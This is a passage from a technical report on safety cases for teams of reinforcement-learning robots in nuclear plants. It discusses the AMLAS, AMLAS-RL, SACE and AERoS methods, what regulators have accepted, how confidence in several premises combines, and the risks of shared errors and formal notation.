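AMLAS begins after someone has set the safety requirements for the whole system. Its argument includes an explicit assumption that the engineers have correctly defined the requirements for the learned component, and the wider safety case has to support this assumption. A team could therefore complete all six stages even if premise 1 were false.

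The York proof doesn't fit neatly into stage 5, because PRISM checks the abstract policy before the robots learn anything. The engineers would do better to use it in stage 3, to justify the limits in the training plan, but they would still have to verify the trained robots in stage 5.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on one simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and have at most a 0.1 probability of hitting an obstacle.

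| Check | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |
| Model checking, with probabilities from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.5 steps | 5.8% |

The third row supports having an independent team with its own plan. The vehicle seemed to meet every requirement until the verifiers started it near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should go back to stage 3.

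The other rows are weaker evidence than they appear. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The model checker's 60.4% probably doesn't settle the question either. The model checker solves its equations exactly, but the probabilities in them are estimates, and even counting successes in 5,000 trials would leave a margin of about 1.4 percentage points.

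The requirement limits the vehicle's time in unsafe zones to 20 steps per mission, but the figures for unsafe zones are averages. If the vehicle spent 5 steps in unsafe zones on 80% of missions and 60 steps on the rest, the average would be 16, but one mission in five would break the limit. The engineers need to report the share of missions that exceed the limit.

### SACE, and what is missing for teams

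Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, cover the system around the learned component. The process has eight stages:

1. Operating context: define what the system does autonomously, where it does it and which situations it may meet.
2. Hazardous scenarios: analyse its decisions and its interactions with the environment to find those that could cause harm.
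3. Safe operating concept: specify how it must behave to control these hazards.
4. Safety requirements: turn the concept into requirements for each level of the design.
5. Design: justify the design decisions at each level.
6. Hazardous failures: find failures that the design itself could introduce, and decide how to control them.
7. Operation out of context: show that the system recognises when it has left the conditions defined in stage 1, and that it has a strategy for keeping the risk low there.
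8. Verification: choose, justify and carry out checks of the requirements.

The early stages supply much of the support for premise 1 that AMLAS assumes. Stage 7 helps with premise 5, since the plant robots would need a way to recognise a leak and a safe place to go. But SACE covers only the work before deployment, so the operator needs a separate process for monitoring the sensors and deciding when the safety case is out of date.

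SACE also focuses on individual systems. Engineers using it must consider how a robot interacts with others, but the guidance doesn't explicitly cover the extra assurance needed when several autonomous systems collaborate.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts AMLAS to robot swarms. In its example, robots collect and return coats at public events. Some requirements apply to the whole swarm, such as having fewer than 10% of the robots stationary outside the delivery site at any time. Others limit how much performance may worsen when, for instance, 10% of the robots lose communication. However, *AERoS* covers behaviour that emerges from the robots' interactions and leaves learning robots for later work.

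So none of these four methods covers several agents that learn together. Engineers could combine the training and verification plans of AMLAS-RL with the team-level requirements of AERoS, but they would also need claims that neither method requires. For example, they would have to show that every combination of actions that the robots' separate limits allow is safe, and that the tests still apply after one robot learns something new or an operator replaces it.

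### What regulators have accepted

Neither Britain's nuclear regulator nor the European Union's aviation regulator appears to have accepted a safety case for a team of robots that use reinforcement learning. Regulators in other sectors may have done so.

*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) worked with nuclear companies and other regulators to examine two possible uses of AI. Both involved supervised learning on images. ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but the report isn't a formal regulatory position, and an independent regulatory team would assess any real application. ONR also notes that nuclear installations currently use few AI systems, particularly for safety-related functions.

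British nuclear operators must show that they have reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", which is more demanding than meeting a fixed limit. A plant policy with a risk of 0.18 meets the limit of 0.20, but if another policy would do the same job with a risk of 0.09 at little extra cost, the operator would have to explain why the robots don't use it. PRISM can help by computing the lowest achievable risk and how much extra battery use each reduction requires.

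The published work on nuclear robots is exploratory. Dennis (2023) presents a safety case for a hypothetical robot as a basis for discussion with ONR. Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, apply SACE to a sealed glovebox in which robot arms handle radioactive samples. The hardware exists, but the AI that would control it is hypothetical. Mulvana and colleagues had completed two of SACE's eight stages and were providing the work to ONR's sandbox. They found no guidance in SACE on how to check that they had considered every relevant environmental condition, so they relied on peer review. Anyone writing a safety case for a robot team in a damaged plant would face the same problem, with many more conditions to consider.

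The EU's aviation regulator has only recently proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning, in a new issue of its AI concept paper that was open for comments until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA still called the issue "proposed" in September. Its first draft rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

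AMLAS itself is used more widely. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, report that it has been applied in healthcare, cars and aerospace and has supported policy and industry guidance. This suggests that regulators would find the structure of a York-style safety case familiar, but they would still have to judge the evidence about teams of learning agents on its own merits.

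### How doubt combines

As calculated earlier, an operator who is 95% confident in each of the five premises can be about 77% confident that all of them are true if they are independent, and 75% if no two can be false at once. 75% is the lowest possible figure, because the probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of their individual probabilities of being false, which is 25%. If the premises are all false in exactly the same circumstances, the figure is 95%.

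If the operator doesn't know how the premises depend on one another, they need 99% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole argument. Confidence in the argument also can't exceed confidence in its weakest premise. If the operator is only 70% confident that the hazard analysis is complete, a better proof can't raise confidence in the argument above 70%.

This remaining doubt can matter more than the risk computed by the model checker. An earlier example derived a limit of 0.002 per patrol from a yearly limit on damage. Suppose the robots meet that limit if all five premises are true, and the operator is 75% confident that they are. In the worst case, a false premise makes damage certain, and the probability of damage is

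0.75 × 0.002 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.25

Even if a false premise raised the risk to only 0.05, the total would be 0.014, seven times the limit. Measuring the radiation in room 4 could reduce both totals much more than redesigning the policy to halve the risk of 0.002, which would hardly change them.

A number such as 95% is hard to justify for a claim like "the hazard list is complete". According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), respondents doubted that anyone could reliably reduce such a qualitative judgement to a single figure. Even if nobody trusts the total, the calculation is still useful for comparing arguments and finding the premise that most needs work.

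Some engineers count defeaters instead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method in which 8|10 means that they have resolved eight of the ten defeaters they identified. But a missing radiation sensor and a misspelt room label count equally. The score also gets worse when a team finds a new defeater, for example going from 8|8 to 8|9, even though the team now knows more about its system.

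### When one mistake affects several items of evidence

In the York method, the same expert may supply both the hazards and the facts for the abstract model. If that expert doesn't know about a leaking pipe in room 5, no property will limit exposure there, and the room will be clean in the model. Engineers who build the simulator from the same facts will leave out the leak too. The proof will be correct and the test patrols will go well, but their results will agree only because both leave out the leak.

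If confidence in each of the five premises stays at 95%, all five are more likely to be true when errors occur together, because the errors affect fewer cases. The harm comes from counting the same knowledge several times. For example, an operator may reach 95% by treating the simulator tests as confirmation of the expert's facts, even though the tests could never have contradicted them.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the expert has missed a radioactive spot. Ten thousand clean patrols in a simulator without the spot leave that chance at 5%, because the patrols would be clean either way. A radiation survey in the real plant would find such a spot 80% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

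(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01

One survey therefore gives better evidence on this question than any number of simulated patrols. A second survey helps less if the engineers use the same instrument at the same positions, because it is likely to miss the same spots.

Independent review and tests in the concrete environment address different defeaters. A reviewer may notice that no property covers collisions, or that a limit on the team's total risk lets one robot take all the radiation. Test patrols are less likely to reveal these gaps if the engineers record only the quantities in their properties. But a reviewer reading documents can't discover that debris has slowed the robots or that they behave strangely after a teammate fails.

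For tests to check the model, the concrete environment must also contain information that the model doesn't. In the AMLAS-RL example, the verifiers were independent of the developers and had their own plan, but both teams apparently used the same simulator, so both could have missed a mistake in its physics.

SACE assumes that engineers already look for common causes, meaning single faults that could disable several parts of a system at once. They could examine their evidence in the same way by listing the people, data and software each item depends on. In the plant, the expert's table of risks would appear under the hazard analysis, the model and perhaps the simulator, so it would be an obvious candidate for an independent check.

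### Does formal notation create false confidence?

Critics argue that a proof can make a weak safety case look strong. Few operators can read PCTL, so they may take "PRISM verified the policy" to mean that the robots are safe. The rest of the case can add to this impression, because engineers who want to deploy the robots may look only for evidence that supports doing so. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this kind of confirmation bias among the published criticisms of safety cases.

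Errors can easily survive in formal notation. The AMLAS-RL paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but its printed properties swap them. As written, they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions and reach the goal on at most 10%. The reported results match the intended requirements, so the mistake may be only in the printed formulas. But a reader who knew only that the vehicle had passed model checking couldn't tell which version of the properties was checked.

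Defenders of formal methods can use the same example, because anyone can find the mistake by comparing two short lists of symbols. If the developers had made it in a test script and reported only "all requirements met", nobody outside the team could have found it. Readers can also see from the plant model's code that it assumes every move succeeds, the robots take turns and nobody is ever in the way. A report of 10,000 successful simulated patrols may depend on the same assumptions without mentioning them.

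This reply is persuasive, but only if somebody reads the formulas and tries to prove them wrong. People who understand the notation can see the assumptions, but they may know little about the plant. The engineers should therefore write each assumption in ordinary language beside the proof and show it to people who work there, such as a technician who has never seen PCTL but knows that two robots won't fit in Hallway A.
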